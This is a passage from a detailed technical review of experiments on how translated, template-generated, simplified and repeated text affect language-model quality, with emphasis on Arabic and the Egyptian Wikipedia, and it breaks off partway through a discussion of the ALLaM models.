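
The first model answered 69 of the 160 prompts correctly and the second answered 73. With 160 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 3.9 percentage points, so a gap of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance. Because both models answered the same prompts, a fairer test would look only at those on which they disagreed, which the paper doesn't list. In the most favourable case, the second model got the same 69 right and four more. Even then, the probability of all four disagreements favouring the same model by chance would be 1 in 8.

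The gap widened to 72 versus 82 correct prompts with 50 guesses, then narrowed to 81 versus 85 with 100. The wider gap might be real, but the team treats the ten-guess score as the measure of a model's actual performance. The paper reports only one score per corpus, and the logs show a single random starting point.

The analogy scores hardly changed without the bot articles. With one guess, four of the five embeddings improved and one got worse, with changes from −0.7 to +1.7 points. The standard error is about 1.3 points for scores near 50%. With ten guesses, three of the five did slightly worse.

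This is unsurprising, because the embeddings lost very little training text. The team removed 479,789 articles, about 40% of the total, but these contained only 8.3 million words, or 3.2% of the corpus. They averaged 17 words each, compared with 349 for the articles that remained. The change should have been bigger for the masked model, because its 128-token limit gives short articles more weight, and bot articles made up about 22% of its training units.

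The published records also leave it unclear which corpus each masked model was trained on. Alshahrani's log for the MSA model labelled as including bot articles shows 248.355 units processed per second for 17,049 seconds over five passes, or about 846,800 units per pass. The paper reports 1,088,502 units in the edition with bot articles and 847,387 without them, so the log closely matches the corpus without bot articles, contrary to the model's label.

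| Model | Units per pass, from the log | Units with bot articles | Units without bot articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main (MSA), labelled "with bots" | about 846,800 | 1,088,502 | 847,387 |
| Moroccan, labelled "with bots" | 4,673 | 5,394 | 4,673 |
| Egyptian (one version only) | about 728,300 | 728,340 | – |

The Moroccan log has the same problem, while the Egyptian log matches its corpus almost exactly. Someone may have copied the wrong logs into the descriptions. The labels may also be swapped, in which case the model with bot articles scored higher, or both models may have trained on the corpus without those articles. The logs alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

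If the labels are right, the experiment shows that a developer can drop nearly half a million bot articles from the Arabic Wikipedia without losing accuracy on these tests. This is weaker than the team's claim that such articles make models worse. The experiment also doesn't isolate machine-translated articles, so the result is about bot-written text in general.

A corresponding test of translation's effect would require removing the template-translated articles from the Egyptian edition and retraining on the rest, but the team had no list of those articles in 2023.

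### Claims about culture, and later work

Alshahrani and colleagues conclude that models trained on automatically produced corpora "lack cultural richness", and advise against using such corpora to capture the opinions of Arabic speakers. Neither test measures cultural richness or how well a model captures those opinions. American almanacs list the capital of Jordan and the currency of Morocco, so knowing them is little evidence of cultural alignment. The team's conclusion about culture may be correct, but it rests on their description of the articles, not on the models' scores.

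The abstract of the lead author's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Representative Pre-training Corpora for Arabic Natural Language Processing* (Alshahrani, 2024), describes the same two tests and a new program that detects template-translated articles, which would make the missing experiment possible. The abstract mentions no new training runs with corpora matched for size or dialect. Researchers have run better-matched experiments on translated text, but mainly in other languages.

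Native Egyptian text exists for a matched comparison. Qarah (2024), in *EgyBERT*, trained a model on 10.4 gigabytes of Egyptian tweets and forum posts. A researcher could train the same masked model on 65.6 million words of this text and compare it with the Egyptian Wikipedia model on prompts in Egyptian Arabic. The two training sets would match in size and dialect, although tweets also differ from encyclopaedia articles in subject and style.

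The 2023 results are also hard to apply to current models, which are far larger and learn from many sources at once. The data for *Nile-Chat* (2025), a family of Egyptian Arabic models, included the September 2024 snapshot of the Egyptian Wikipedia (about 80 million words), 439 million words of Egyptian web text, and about 62 million words from social media, forums and song lyrics. A model trained on such a mixture can learn from other texts what the templates leave out. Alshahrani and colleagues tested the Egyptian Wikipedia only as a model's entire training corpus, so their scores don't measure the harm it does as a small part of a larger one.

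## Small models trained on translated, simplified or repeated text

Several teams have isolated the effect of the training text better than the Wikipedia comparison did, by keeping the model fixed and controlling more closely how the texts differ. Their models are small, mostly under a billion parameters, because the method requires training dozens of them.

### English translated from 24 languages

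Kunz trained models with 125 million parameters on English text machine-translated from 24 languages, one language per model, and compared them with a model trained on native English web pages. The translations come from FineTranslations, a collection of web pages translated into English by Google's Gemma 3 model. Kunz trained each model on 100 megabytes of text in one round and up to a gigabyte in another. The models share a tokenizer, so their perplexities are comparable.

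Kunz measured perplexity on native English web pages and on sentences from Wikinews, Wikibooks and Wikivoyage. The grammar test, BLiMP, consists of sentence pairs such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it assigns lower perplexity to the grammatical sentence, so guessing yields 50%.

| Training text | Web perplexity, 100 MB | Web perplexity, 1 GB | News perplexity, 1 GB | Grammar, 100 MB | Grammar, 1 GB |
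|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native English | 29.06 | 15.25 | 11.75 | 67.14% | 75.44% |
| Translated from Swedish | 38.22 | 20.96 | 14.21 | 67.67% | 74.37% |
| Translated from Tamil | 46.80 | 25.19 | 14.09 | 67.54% | 73.49% |
| Translated from Arabic | 46.47 | 23.53 | 13.53 | 65.14% | 70.89% |
| Translated from Javanese | 46.95 | 24.68 | 15.40 | 65.30% | 68.95% |

With a gigabyte of training text, no model trained on translations matched the one trained on native English. The model trained on translations from Arabic had a web perplexity 54% higher than the native model's. Its grammar score was 4.55 points lower, which is about 18% of the native model's lead over guessing. It fell furthest behind on quantifiers (words such as "every" and "few"), scoring 64.17% against the native model's 77.80%. On irregular forms, such as "forgotten" rather than "forgot", it scored higher than the native model,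 with 89.50% against 84.30%.

The web perplexities probably exaggerate the harm. The native model's training text came from the same collection as the test pages, which gave it an advantage in subject and style. On the other three sources, the gap between the Arabic-derived model and the native one was 15% for news, 18% for textbooks and 25% for travel guides. Subject matter also differs between the translated corpora. Kunz's software found 45,654 names of people in 10 megabytes of text translated from Telugu, and 24,694 in the same amount of native English. Even with perfect translations, a model can predict English web pages badly because its training text was about other people and places.

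The amount of text mattered more than whether it was translated. Nineteen of the languages had enough text for a gigabyte of translations, and all 19 models trained on that much beat the model trained on 100 megabytes of native text in both web perplexity and grammar. Their worst perplexity was 25.95, compared with 29.06 for the native model, and their lowest grammar score was 68.95%, compared with 67.14%.

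#### What predicts a good score

Kunz also looked for properties of the translated corpora that correlate with good scores. The table below gives the correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Lower perplexity is better, so a negative correlation with it is good.

| Property | Web perplexity, 100 MB | Web perplexity, 1 GB | Grammar, 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary (type-token ratio) | −0.51 | −0.01 | −0.32 |
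| Quality of Gemma's translations from that language | −0.80 | −0.82 | weak |
| Grammatical similarity of the source language to English | −0.17 | −0.43 | +0.61 |

Only the values −0.51, −0.80, −0.82 and +0.61 are statistically significant. A varied vocabulary helped with 100 megabytes of text but not with a gigabyte. Kunz found that the 19 languages in both rounds still showed the link at 100 megabytes, so the difference wasn't due to the five languages that dropped out of the larger round. Perhaps even a repetitive gigabyte contains most of the words that a model this small can learn.

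Translation quality was the best predictor of perplexity at both sizes, but it didn't predict grammar scores. Those were higher when the source language was structurally similar to English. A translation that follows a Swedish sentence closely will often be normal English, but one that follows an Arabic sentence closely may not be. The link was strongest for agreement, as in "the cats sleep", with a correlation of 0.74. These figures are imprecise because similarity scores were available for only 17 of the 19 languages. The true value of the 0.61 correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

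Translated text carries systematic traces of its source language. A model trained on translations from one language was somewhat better at predicting translations from a grammatically similar one. Kunz therefore suggests that mixing several source languages might make a translated corpus more varied.

Kunz describes the results as close to an upper bound on the quality of translated data, because software translates into English better than into smaller languages. Arabic text translated from English would probably contain more errors and more traces of its source. But developers who translate into Arabic can choose good English pages, while Kunz's source texts were ordinary web pages. The losses in the table therefore can't be used to predict the losses for Arabic.

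### Indonesian and Tamil

In *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, Velasco and Roque (2025) started with English text, as most developers do, and translated it into Indonesian and Tamil with OPUS-MT, a family of small, free translation programs. Half of the English text was educational web pages, and the rest came from Wikipedia and a mixed collection of web pages, books, academic papers and social media.

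The quality of the translations differed greatly. On BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much of its wording matches a human translation, the Indonesian program scored 38.7 and the Tamil program 4.6. That is very low, even though BLEU can understate the quality of Tamil translations, because Tamil words often carry several endings and one wrong ending makes the whole word count as a mismatch.

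For each language, Velasco and Roque trained models of 124, 355 and 774 million parameters on native text, on translations, and on translations of simplified English. They then continued pretraining the translation-trained models on some native text. The grammar test again uses pairs of sentences, so guessing yields 50%. The table shows training tokens in billions and grammar scores in percent.

| Training text | Indonesian tokens | 124M | 355M | 774M | Tamil tokens | 124M | 355M | 774M |
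|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 4.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 57.4 | 5.0 | 71.5 | 62.8 | 70.9 |
| Translated | 2.9 | 47.6 | 50.5 | 49.7 | 4.8 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 62.8 |
| Translated, then native | 2.9 + 1.0 | 52.9 | 53.7 | 54.5 | 4.8 + 2.5 | 69.1 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Simplified and translated | 2.7 | 46.6 | 49.5 | 49.7 | 5.2 | 61.3 | 65.1 | 62.8 |
| Simplified and translated, then native | 2.7 + 1.0 | 52.4 | 52.1 | 56.3 | 5.2 + 2.5 | 72.1 | 76.0 | 70.9 |

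Continued pretraining on native text raised every score, by 2.6 to 6.6 points in Indonesian and 2.9 to 10.9 in Tamil. The finer differences are hard to trust. The Indonesian models trained only on translations did no better than guessing, and the best native model reached only 57.4%. In Tamil, the medium-sized native model scored about 8 points below the smaller and larger ones, which is most likely noise. Different models also often got identical Tamil scores, so the test may contain few questions.

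On 200 million tokens of held-out native text, which is a more reliable test, larger models trained on translations generally had lower loss than smaller ones, except for the largest Tamil model trained on simplified text. This suggests that the larger models had not simply become better at imitating the quirks of the translation software.

Models trained on translations and then on native text also had lower loss than models trained on the same amount of native text alone. In Tamil, they even outperformed the model trained on 5 billion native tokens, despite using only half as many. Velasco and Roque conclude that translations help models get more out of limited native text.

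The comparison favours the translations, though, because the models that used them trained for longer. In Tamil, those models trained on at least 7.3 billion tokens in total, against 5 billion for the native one. A developer short of native Tamil may not mind the extra computation, but could also use it to train on the native text several times, which Velasco and Roque didn't test.

They also fine-tuned the models, training them further on examples of a particular task. At the largest size, the Tamil model trained only on translations scored 90.6% at telling positive reviews from negative ones, against 86.2% for the native model. Its Indonesian counterpart scored 61.6% at judging whether one sentence follows from another, against 56.6% for the native model. The native models still did better at detecting toxic comments in Indonesian, a task that depends more on local culture. The test questions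 were native, but all the fine-tuning examples were translated from English, which may have helped the models already trained on translated text.

#### Simplifying the English first

Of these experiments, the one using simplified text comes closest to a controlled test of shallow text. Before translation, Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, rewrote the English for school pupils. For example, it turned a 22-word sentence about the benefits of being relaxed into "Staying calm helps you face challenges more clearly and find better solutions." The rewritten corpus had 7% fewer words and 25% fewer distinct words.

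In both languages and at all three sizes, models trained on the simplified version predicted native text less well. Velasco and Roque attribute this to the loss of variety in words and sentence structure. Native writers use rare words and long sentences, and a model trained on few examples of these assigns them low probabilities. The amount of training text can't explain the Tamil result, because the simplified Tamil corpus was the larger of the two.

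Simplification also introduced errors, which may explain part of the harm. About 22% of the rewritten paragraphs were 80% or less similar in meaning to the originals, by an automatic measure. The fragment "and resulted in considerable" became "The hurricane caused a lot of damage", though the original mentions no hurricane. In other cases, Llama wrote a note about the required output format instead of rewriting the text.

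The grammar scores don't show a consistent disadvantage for simplified text. Velasco and Roque write that natural text consistently beat simplified text on this test, but their table shows a tie at the largest size in both languages. After continued pretraining, the simplified version scored higher in three of six comparisons.

Simplified text is also much more varied than the articles in the Egyptian Wikipedia. It still covers billions of words on many subjects, and its paragraphs need not follow a common pattern. The experiment therefore measures the effect of plain language, but not the effect of text that is also short and formulaic.

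### Children's stories in Indian languages and Arabic

TinyStories is a collection of about two million English stories that OpenAI's models wrote with a preschool vocabulary. Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li created it in 2023 to show that very small models can write coherently if their training text is simple enough. Researchers have since made versions in other languages by translating the stories or having a language model write new ones.

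Patil, Inamdar and colleagues (2025), in *Regional Tiny Stories*, compared the two methods in Hindi and Bengali. They translated the English stories with Google Translate and NLLB, Meta's translation model, and used GPT-4o-mini to write new stories directly in each language. They then trained 54-million-parameter models on each set and had GPT-4o grade the models' output out of ten for context, completeness, creativity, fluency and grammar.

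| Language | Trained on translated stories | Trained on stories generated in the language |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 6.39 | 8.16 |
| Bengali | 7.08 | 8.02 |

Patil and colleagues suggest that foreign names, unnatural phrasing and translation noise held back the models trained on translations. These explanations are plausible, but the two sets of stories also differ in other ways. There were 1.8 million translated stories per language and 2.2 million generated ones. The generated stories also came from a different model with more elaborate prompts, which the team chose because they produced the best stories in tests. It would have been fairer to generate new English stories with the same prompts and translate those.

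The grading may also have favoured the generated stories, since GPT-4o was judging imitations of writing by a smaller model from the same family. No human graded the stories, and the team trained each model only once because of limited computing power. Neither set was written by people, so the experiment compares translated text with generated text and gives little evidence of how either compares with native writing.

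In 2024, Boughorbel, Parvez and Hawasly trained models on a version of TinyStories translated into Arabic with NLLB. According to Patil and colleagues, the models had various quality problems but improved significantly after further training on stories that GPT-4 had written in Arabic, about 1% as much text. This fits the Indonesian and Tamil results, in which relatively brief training on better text also made up for some of the weaknesses of translations.

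The Arabic translations may have needed repair partly because many were poor. *Arabic Automatic Story Generation with Large Language Models* (2024) translated 1.13 million of the English stories with Google Translate and kept only those whose meaning was at least 92% similar to the original, according to a program that compares sentences across languages. That left 545,000 stories, or 48.3%. The rest weren't necessarily mistranslated, since a lower threshold would have kept more of them.

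Developers still translate stories when they have no alternative. *Multilingual TinyStories* (2026) presents a collection of stories in Indian languages. Google Translate produced the text for ten of the languages, and the developers warn that this text may contain translation artifacts and unidiomatic phrasing.

### Repeated text

Template translation repeats the same sentences throughout a corpus. Most experiments on repetition use exact copies of documents, which are easier to control.

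In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, 90% of the tokens were text that the model saw once, and the other 10% were copies of a smaller set. The team varied the size of that set, so the repeated 10% could be, for example, 1% of the data seen 10 times or 0.01% seen 1,000 times.

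An intermediate number of copies did the most harm. When a model with 800 million parameters saw 0.1% of the data 100 times, it performed about as well as a model half its size. Far fewer or far more copies did little damage. The team suspects that a model can memorise a tiny set using very little of its capacity and can't memorise a large one, but that memorising a medium-sized set uses up much of its capacity.

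Repetition hurt some skills more than others. The team measured how well models predicted a paragraph of *Harry Potter* that appeared 11 times in a row, which should be easy after the first time. When only 3% of the training text was repeated, some models did as badly on this test as models a third of their size, although their overall loss was no worse than that of models 15% smaller.

These results are now old, and the design gave every model the same amount of text, whatever its size. Researchers have since widely adopted the rule that a model makes efficient use of computing power at about 20 tokens per parameter. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment on that basis, with models of 34 to 344 million parameters. They again made 10% of the tokens copies, so the number of copies R and the size of the copied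 set D are linked to the total number of training tokens T:

R × D = 0.1 × T

At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, of which some 690 million were copies. The damage peaked at about 155 copies of a set of roughly 4.5 million tokens. For the smallest model, it peaked at about 1,400 copies of a set of only 50,000 tokens. Larger models can memorise more, so only a larger set uses up their capacity.

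Across all the runs, the worst number of copies raised the loss by only 1.0% to 4.2%. But small reductions in loss require a lot of extra computing, so Chudnovsky and colleagues converted the damage into wasted computing power:

Compute-equivalent gain = computing needed to reach the same loss without copies / computing actually used

A value of 1 means no damage. At 20 tokens per parameter, the worst values were 0.81 for the smallest model and 0.67 for the largest. The largest model could have reached the same loss with two thirds of the computing power if it had trained on text without copies.

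If a tenth of the training text had taught the model nothing but done no harm, roughly a tenth of the computing power would have been wasted. The actual waste was a third, so the copies must have interfered with learning from the rest of the text. The exact figure is less certain than the pattern because it was calculated from a curve fitted to just six training runs.

Repeating a whole corpus a few times is much less harmful. According to Chudnovsky and colleagues, earlier work by Niklas Muennighoff and others found that up to about four passes do almost no harm. This matters for the Indonesian and Tamil study, which didn't compare translated text with repeated native text. Four passes over 1 billion native Indonesian tokens would have taken about as much training as 2.9 billion translated tokens followed by 1 billion native ones, and might have worked as well.

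#### Copies and templates

A model that sees an exact copy of an article for the hundredth time can predict all of it. If the articles are instead made from one template, like the one about Walter Pell, the invented baseball player, the model can predict the fixed words of the hundredth article but not the new player's name, town or dates.

This could make templates less or more harmful than copies. They are less repetitive, and each one adds a few facts. But memorising thousands of obscure names and dates may use up capacity the model needs for more useful things. Templates are also harder to remove, because deduplication programs that look for identical documents won't catch them.

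The numbers from the copying experiments don't apply to the Egyptian Wikipedia either, because those experiments repeated entire documents, while the Egyptian Wikipedia repeats phrases among names and coordinates that change every time. Its most common ten-word phrase occurs 222,935 times and accounts for about 3% of the words in the articles that survived text extraction. That is far more than the 155 or 1,400 copies at which damage peaked in the experiments, but it doesn't establish that a model would memorise the phrase quickly and with little damage.

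In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied another kind of near-copy, documents with the same meaning but different wording. They translated 1,000 English web texts into Chinese, French and German. For each version, they calculated the gradient, the direction in which training on that text would change the model's internal numbers. The model learns similar things from texts with similar gradients.

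In weak models, the gradients of a text and its translation were often no more similar than those of two unrelated English texts. Similarity depended on shared wording and language. In stronger models, the gradients of a text and its translation were more alike. A strong model trained on an English page may therefore learn less about its subject from the Arabic translation than the translation's length suggests.

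Template articles are the opposite case, with nearly the same wording but different facts. If the same pattern holds for them, they would affect weak models almost as exact copies do, while stronger models would respond more to the facts that change. Templates would then be less of a problem for larger models, unlike exact copies, which became more of a problem as models grew.

Neither Chudnovsky and colleagues nor Kazdan and colleagues trained models on template articles. Chudnovsky and colleagues mention "paraphrased templates" among the things that remain in cleaned corpora, but tested only exact copies. Kazdan and colleagues also used exact copies in their training runs, as a worst-case substitute for texts with the same meaning, because they couldn't train models large enough to recognise such texts. A direct test would write up 100,000 sets of facts about real people twice, once using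 a single Arabic template and once in varied Arabic, then train models on each version and give them the same tests.

### Where the experiments disagree

All these experiments change the text while keeping the model design the same, and most of them measure how well the model predicts or produces ordinary language. Kunz found that models got worse when translated text replaced the same amount of native text, while Velasco and Roque found that models got better when translated text was added to a limited supply of native text. Both results can be true, and they differ mainly because the experiments tested different things.

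The studies disagree more seriously about variety. Velasco and Roque, who trained models on billions of tokens, attribute the poor results of simplified text to its less varied words and sentences. Kunz found that variety of vocabulary stopped predicting perplexity once models had as little as a gigabyte of training text. But Kunz's corpora also differ in subject matter and translation quality, and either difference could hide an effect of vocabulary. Velasco and Roque kept the subject matter roughly constant, so their study is better evidence that simplification does harm. It doesn't show that less varied vocabulary is the cause, because the rewriting also shortened sentences and added errors.

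The evidence on translation quality also conflicts. Translation quality was the best predictor of perplexity in Kunz's study, but Velasco and Roque got their most favourable results in Tamil, the language with by far the worse translations. Continued pretraining used two and a half times as much native text for the Tamil models as for the Indonesian ones, which may have made up for the translation errors. The native Tamil corpus may also have been a weaker baseline. Training Tamil models on the output of a good and a bad translation program, with everything else the same, would help settle the question.

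The largest model trained on translated text in the comparisons above had 774 million parameters. Larger models benefited more from translations in Indonesian and Tamil, but exact copies harmed them more. The English source text may also matter. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) describes a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens of translated text. The model matched or beat multilingual models of similar size trained on far more data.

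## Larger models trained on translations of selected English text

Translated text has worked best when developers selected good English pages before translating them. In 2025, the largest public experiment of this kind produced a model that scored about as well on Arabic tests as an Arabic-focused model of the same size. In an earlier experiment by the same team, models trained on translated educational pages outperformed models trained on native web pages on most tests. But most of these tests were also translated from English, which may have exaggerated the benefit.

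### A model trained on translated lessons

The source material for *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* was FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English web pages selected automatically for their educational value. The team took a random sample of about 100 billion tokens, or roughly 97 million pages, and produced versions in nine languages: Arabic, French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Welsh. The process had three steps:

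1. A program split each English page into sentences.
2. NLLB-200-1.3B, one of the smaller versions of Meta's translation model, translated each sentence separately.
3. The team's software joined the translated sentences in their original order and restored the line breaks.

Translating sentences separately loses context. For example, "It is round" needs a feminine form in Arabic if the previous sentence was about the Earth, but nothing in the sentence itself shows this. In the preprint of *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, the team says it deliberately chose a small translation model to see how noisier translations would affect training. Translation took at most 168 GPU hours per language, compared with 8,366 for training the language model.

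The finished corpus, TransWebEdu, has 1.7 trillion tokens, including the English originals. The Arabic and English portions contain the same pages, but Arabic takes up 311 billion tokens and English 115 billion because the team used Meta's Llama 2 tokenizer, which splits Arabic into very small pieces. An average page takes 3,201 tokens in Arabic and 1,182 in English. The team trained TransWebLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on about 1.5 trillion tokens from this corpus. The English pages were the only native text in its training data.

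The table compares its Arabic scores, in percent, with those of other small models of the time. In the tests, a model answers school science questions (ARC), picks the best continuation of a short description (HellaSwag), judges whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI), and picks the right ending to a story (XStoryCloze).

| Model | Parameters | Average | ARC | HellaSwag | XNLI | XStoryCloze |
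|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais | 1.3B | 39.59 | 27.86 | 35.62 | 35.28 | 59.61 |
| TransWebLLM | 1.3B | 39.41 | 30.25 | 34.35 | 36.00 | 57.02 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B | 38.83 | 30.85 | 33.75 | 35.75 | 54.97 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B | 37.85 | 24.89 | 33.40 | 35.10 | 58.02 |
| Gemma | 2.6B | 37.19 | 27.06 | 32.29 | 35.10 | 54.31 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.3B | 34.64 | 22.47 | 30.53 | 34.18 | 51.38 |
| Guessing | – | 33 | 25 | 25 | 33 | 50 |

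TransWebLLM did about as well as Jais, a model built for Arabic and English, and better than a Gemma model twice its size. It also did better than Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, which were trained on 9 trillion and 36 trillion tokens, though presumably only a small part of that was Arabic.

All these scores are low. TransWebLLM averaged only 6 points above chance, and no model in the table beat chance by more than 3 points on XNLI. The ranking therefore depends mainly on the other three tests. TransWebLLM beat Jais by 2.4 points on science questions but scored 1.3 points lower on HellaSwag and 2.6 points lower on story endings. One would expect this pattern from a model trained on translated lessons and no native Arabic.

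The 0.18-point gap between the two averages is too small to be meaningful. The preprint reported 39.97% for Jais and 39.30% for TransWebLLM. The team downloaded Jais as a finished model, so the 0.38-point change in its score since the preprint must have come from how the team ran the tests.

In other languages, TransWebLLM's ranking depended on how much text its competitors were trained on. The next table shows average scores for five languages. The tests differ between languages, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

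| Language | TransWebLLM | Best general multilingual model | Best regional or single-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 43.76 | 40.23 (Gemma) | 40.25 (AfriTeVa) |
| Welsh | 38.52 | 32.32 (Qwen3) | 37.26 (BritLLM) |
| Arabic | 39.41 | 38.83 (Qwen3) | 39.59 (Jais) |
| Indonesian | 47.48 | 50.28 (Qwen3) | 49.84 (Sailor2) |
| French | 46.57 | 53.09 (Qwen3) | 48.23 (EuroLLM) |

TransWebLLM led in Swahili and Welsh, which have little text online, and trailed by more than 6 points in French, which has a great deal. Arabic fell in between.

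The team also tested TransWebLLM on Global-MMLU, a harder set of four-choice exam questions on many subjects. It scored 26.63% in Arabic, barely better than guessing. Jais, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 scored no higher than 28%, but Qwen3 scored 45.45%. Training on translated lessons was therefore not enough for a model of this size to pass exams in Arabic. Its Arabic score rose to 30.44% after further training on native web pages, multiple-choice questions, code, and questions with answers.

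### Translated lessons against native web pages

Comparisons with Jais or Qwen3 don't isolate the effect of translated text, because those models also differ in design, tokenizer and other training data. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had already run a better-controlled experiment in French, German and Spanish, in *Multilingual Pretraining Using a Large Corpus Machine-Translated from a Single Source Language*. They trained two 1.3-billion-parameter models with identical settings, each on about 515 billion tokens.

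CuatroLLM was trained on 63 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu in English and translations of the same pages into the three other languages. WebOnlyLLM was trained on the same English pages, plus ordinary web pages in all four languages. The team had filtered the ordinary pages with simple quality rules and removed near-duplicates. Higher scores are better in every row of the table.

| Test | CuatroLLM (translated lessons) | WebOnlyLLM (native web pages) |
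|---|---|---|
| French, average of five tests | 38.53 | 36.81 |
| German, average of five tests | 37.58 | 36.11 |
| Spanish, average of five tests | 38.50 | 36.61 |
| English, average of eight tests | 54.58 | 50.47 |
| Answering questions about French passages (FQuAD) | 46.86 | 34.50 |
| French trivia | 43.11 | 39.14 |
| Summarising French news (OrangeSum) | 15.35 | 17.65 |

Models trained on translated lessons had averages 1.5 to 1.9 points higher across the three languages than models trained on native web pages, and scored 12 points higher on answering questions about French passages. Models trained on native pages did better on summarisation, where the score depends on how closely the wording matches a summary written by a French journalist, and scored 0.4 points higher on writing questions about French passages. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary web text helps a model with formatting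 and style.

The largest gap in average scores was in English, where CuatroLLM led by 4.1 points. Neither model's English text was translated, so translation can't be the direct cause. CuatroLLM's English text came entirely from educational pages, while WebOnlyLLM's also included general web text. CuatroLLM's educational material in other languages may also have helped on the English tests. CuatroLLM most likely led because educational pages prepare a model for these tests better than ordinary web pages do.

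The experiment therefore measures only the net effect of a gain from better content and a possible loss from translation. A third model trained on native French pages selected for educational value, such as lessons that French teachers put online, would have shown how much was lost by translating.

Adding translations didn't harm the model's English. Wang and colleagues also trained a model of the same size on 515 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu in English only, and it scored 54.56, against 54.58 for the four-language model. The English-only model went through the same 63 billion tokens about eight times and probably learned little from the later passes. For a developer who has used up a good English collection, translating it into other languages may be a better use of computing power than repeating it.

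### The choice of translation software

The same team also compared two programs for translating the same 64 billion English tokens. NLLB translated them sentence by sentence, while Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, translated them in longer chunks, which preserves more context. The team then trained one model on each version for 470 billion tokens.

The models performed almost equally, averaging 46.57 for NLLB and 46.47 for Mistral, or 43.71 and 43.47 without English, which neither program translated. Sentence-by-sentence translation evidently did not hurt performance much on these tests.

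Translation quality may still matter. French, German and Spanish are among the easiest languages for translation software, so both sets of translations may have been good enough. The tests are also mostly multiple-choice, and a model can pick the right answer to a science question even if its own sentences are clumsy. In Kunz's experiment, where translation quality varied more, it was closely linked to perplexity.

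Doshi, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024) found a much larger difference between two source languages. In *Do Not Worry if You Do Not Have Data*, they trained models with 28 million parameters on English text translated from Hindi or from Gujarati. On nine English tests, the model trained on translations from Hindi averaged 67.04 and the one trained on translations from Gujarati averaged 59.08, compared with 70.93 for the native-English model. They suggest that the translations from Gujarati were worse. They also note that Hindi web pages often mix in English, which may have made the translations from Hindi closer to ordinary English.

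### Filtering the translations

Doshi and colleagues mainly set out to test a filter for translated text. They first trained a tiny model of 28 million parameters on native text in the target language. They then used it to calculate the perplexity of each translated document and removed those with high perplexity, assuming that text unlike native writing was probably badly translated. The method requires few resources because it needs neither the original document nor a large model.

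The team trained new models on native text, on unfiltered translations, and on filtered translations. It then trained some of the translation-trained models further on native text, using 10% as many tokens as in their original training. The table shows average scores on language-understanding tests. The Hindi and English models had 85 million parameters and the Gujarati models had 28 million.

| Training text | Hindi | Gujarati | English (translated from Hindi) |
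|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 77.60 | 79.95 | 76.87 |
| Translated | 74.26 | 77.65 | 71.84 |
| Translated, plus 10% native | 75.67 | 78.47 | 73.78 |
| Translated and filtered | 76.63 | 79.55 | 74.60 |
| Translated and filtered, plus 10% native | 77.52 | 80.23 | 75.83 |

Filtering recovered most of the loss in Hindi and Gujarati and more than half of it in English. Adding some native text brought the Hindi model level with its native counterpart and put the Gujarati model slightly ahead of its own. This last comparison slightly favors the translations, because the native models didn't get an extra 10% of training.

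Filtering helped less with writing. On Hindi generation tasks, such as producing headlines and summaries, models trained on filtered and unfiltered translations scored 31.13 and 31.14, against 32.04 for the native model. On CoLA, which tests grammar by having models judge whether English sentences are acceptable, the native model scored 40.26 and the model trained on unfiltered translations scored 31.10. Filtering and native text together raised the latter score only to 35.75.

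These models are thousands of times smaller than today's leading ones, so their exact scores are now mainly of historical interest. But developers still translate large corpora and estimate which translations are bad. In *KletterMix*, Kraus, Härle and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to 725 billion tokens of German translated from ClimbMix, a carefully selected English corpus.

The team's software translated most documents whole. It split long ones into chunks and gave the translation model the end of the previous chunk's translation with each new chunk, which helps keep terms and pronouns consistent. A quality-estimation program, COMETKiwi, compared a sample of the translations with their originals. Running it on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the team trained a lighter program to predict COMETKiwi's scores from the German text alone.

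The program that needs less computation uses clues such as repeated words, unusual characters, and signs that a text isn't in German. It detects visibly faulty output but, as Kraus and colleagues acknowledge, can't detect a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. For example, a translation that turned a baseball pitcher into a jug would pass if the surrounding German was normal.

In matched training runs, 0.6-billion-parameter models trained on KletterMix did better on German tests than those trained on established German corpora. German has far more text online than Arabic or Swahili, so a shortage of native text probably doesn't explain the improvement. Kraus and colleagues argue that English corpora are better curated, and that translation can transfer their range of subjects and sources to another language.

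### Translated text in Arabic models

By 2024, developers of Arabic models were adding translations on a large scale. *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024) describes models from Saudi Arabia's national AI centre with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Exactly half of the 540 billion tokens in their Arabic corpus were translated from English, and the rest were natural Arabic. The full training mixture also included 660 billion tokens of English and code.

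The translations supplied subjects that the natural text lacked, as the make-up of the two halves shows:

| Type of text | Natural Arabic (270 billion tokens) | Translated Arabic (270 billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 71% | 65% |
| Books | 13% | 12% |
| News | 14% | none |
| Science | none | 22% |
| Wikipedia | 0.70% | 0.61% |

All of the scientific text, about 59 billion tokens, was translated from English papers, while all of the news was natural Arabic. Training a model only on the natural half would therefore have included the news but none of the scientific text.

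Bari and colleagues report a small experiment on the effect of the translations. They compared training runs with and without translated text and found three differences:

- Training loss was lower without translations. This doesn't show that translations made the model worse, because the two runs were predicting different text.
- Training was more stable with translations, with fewer sudden spikes in the gradients.
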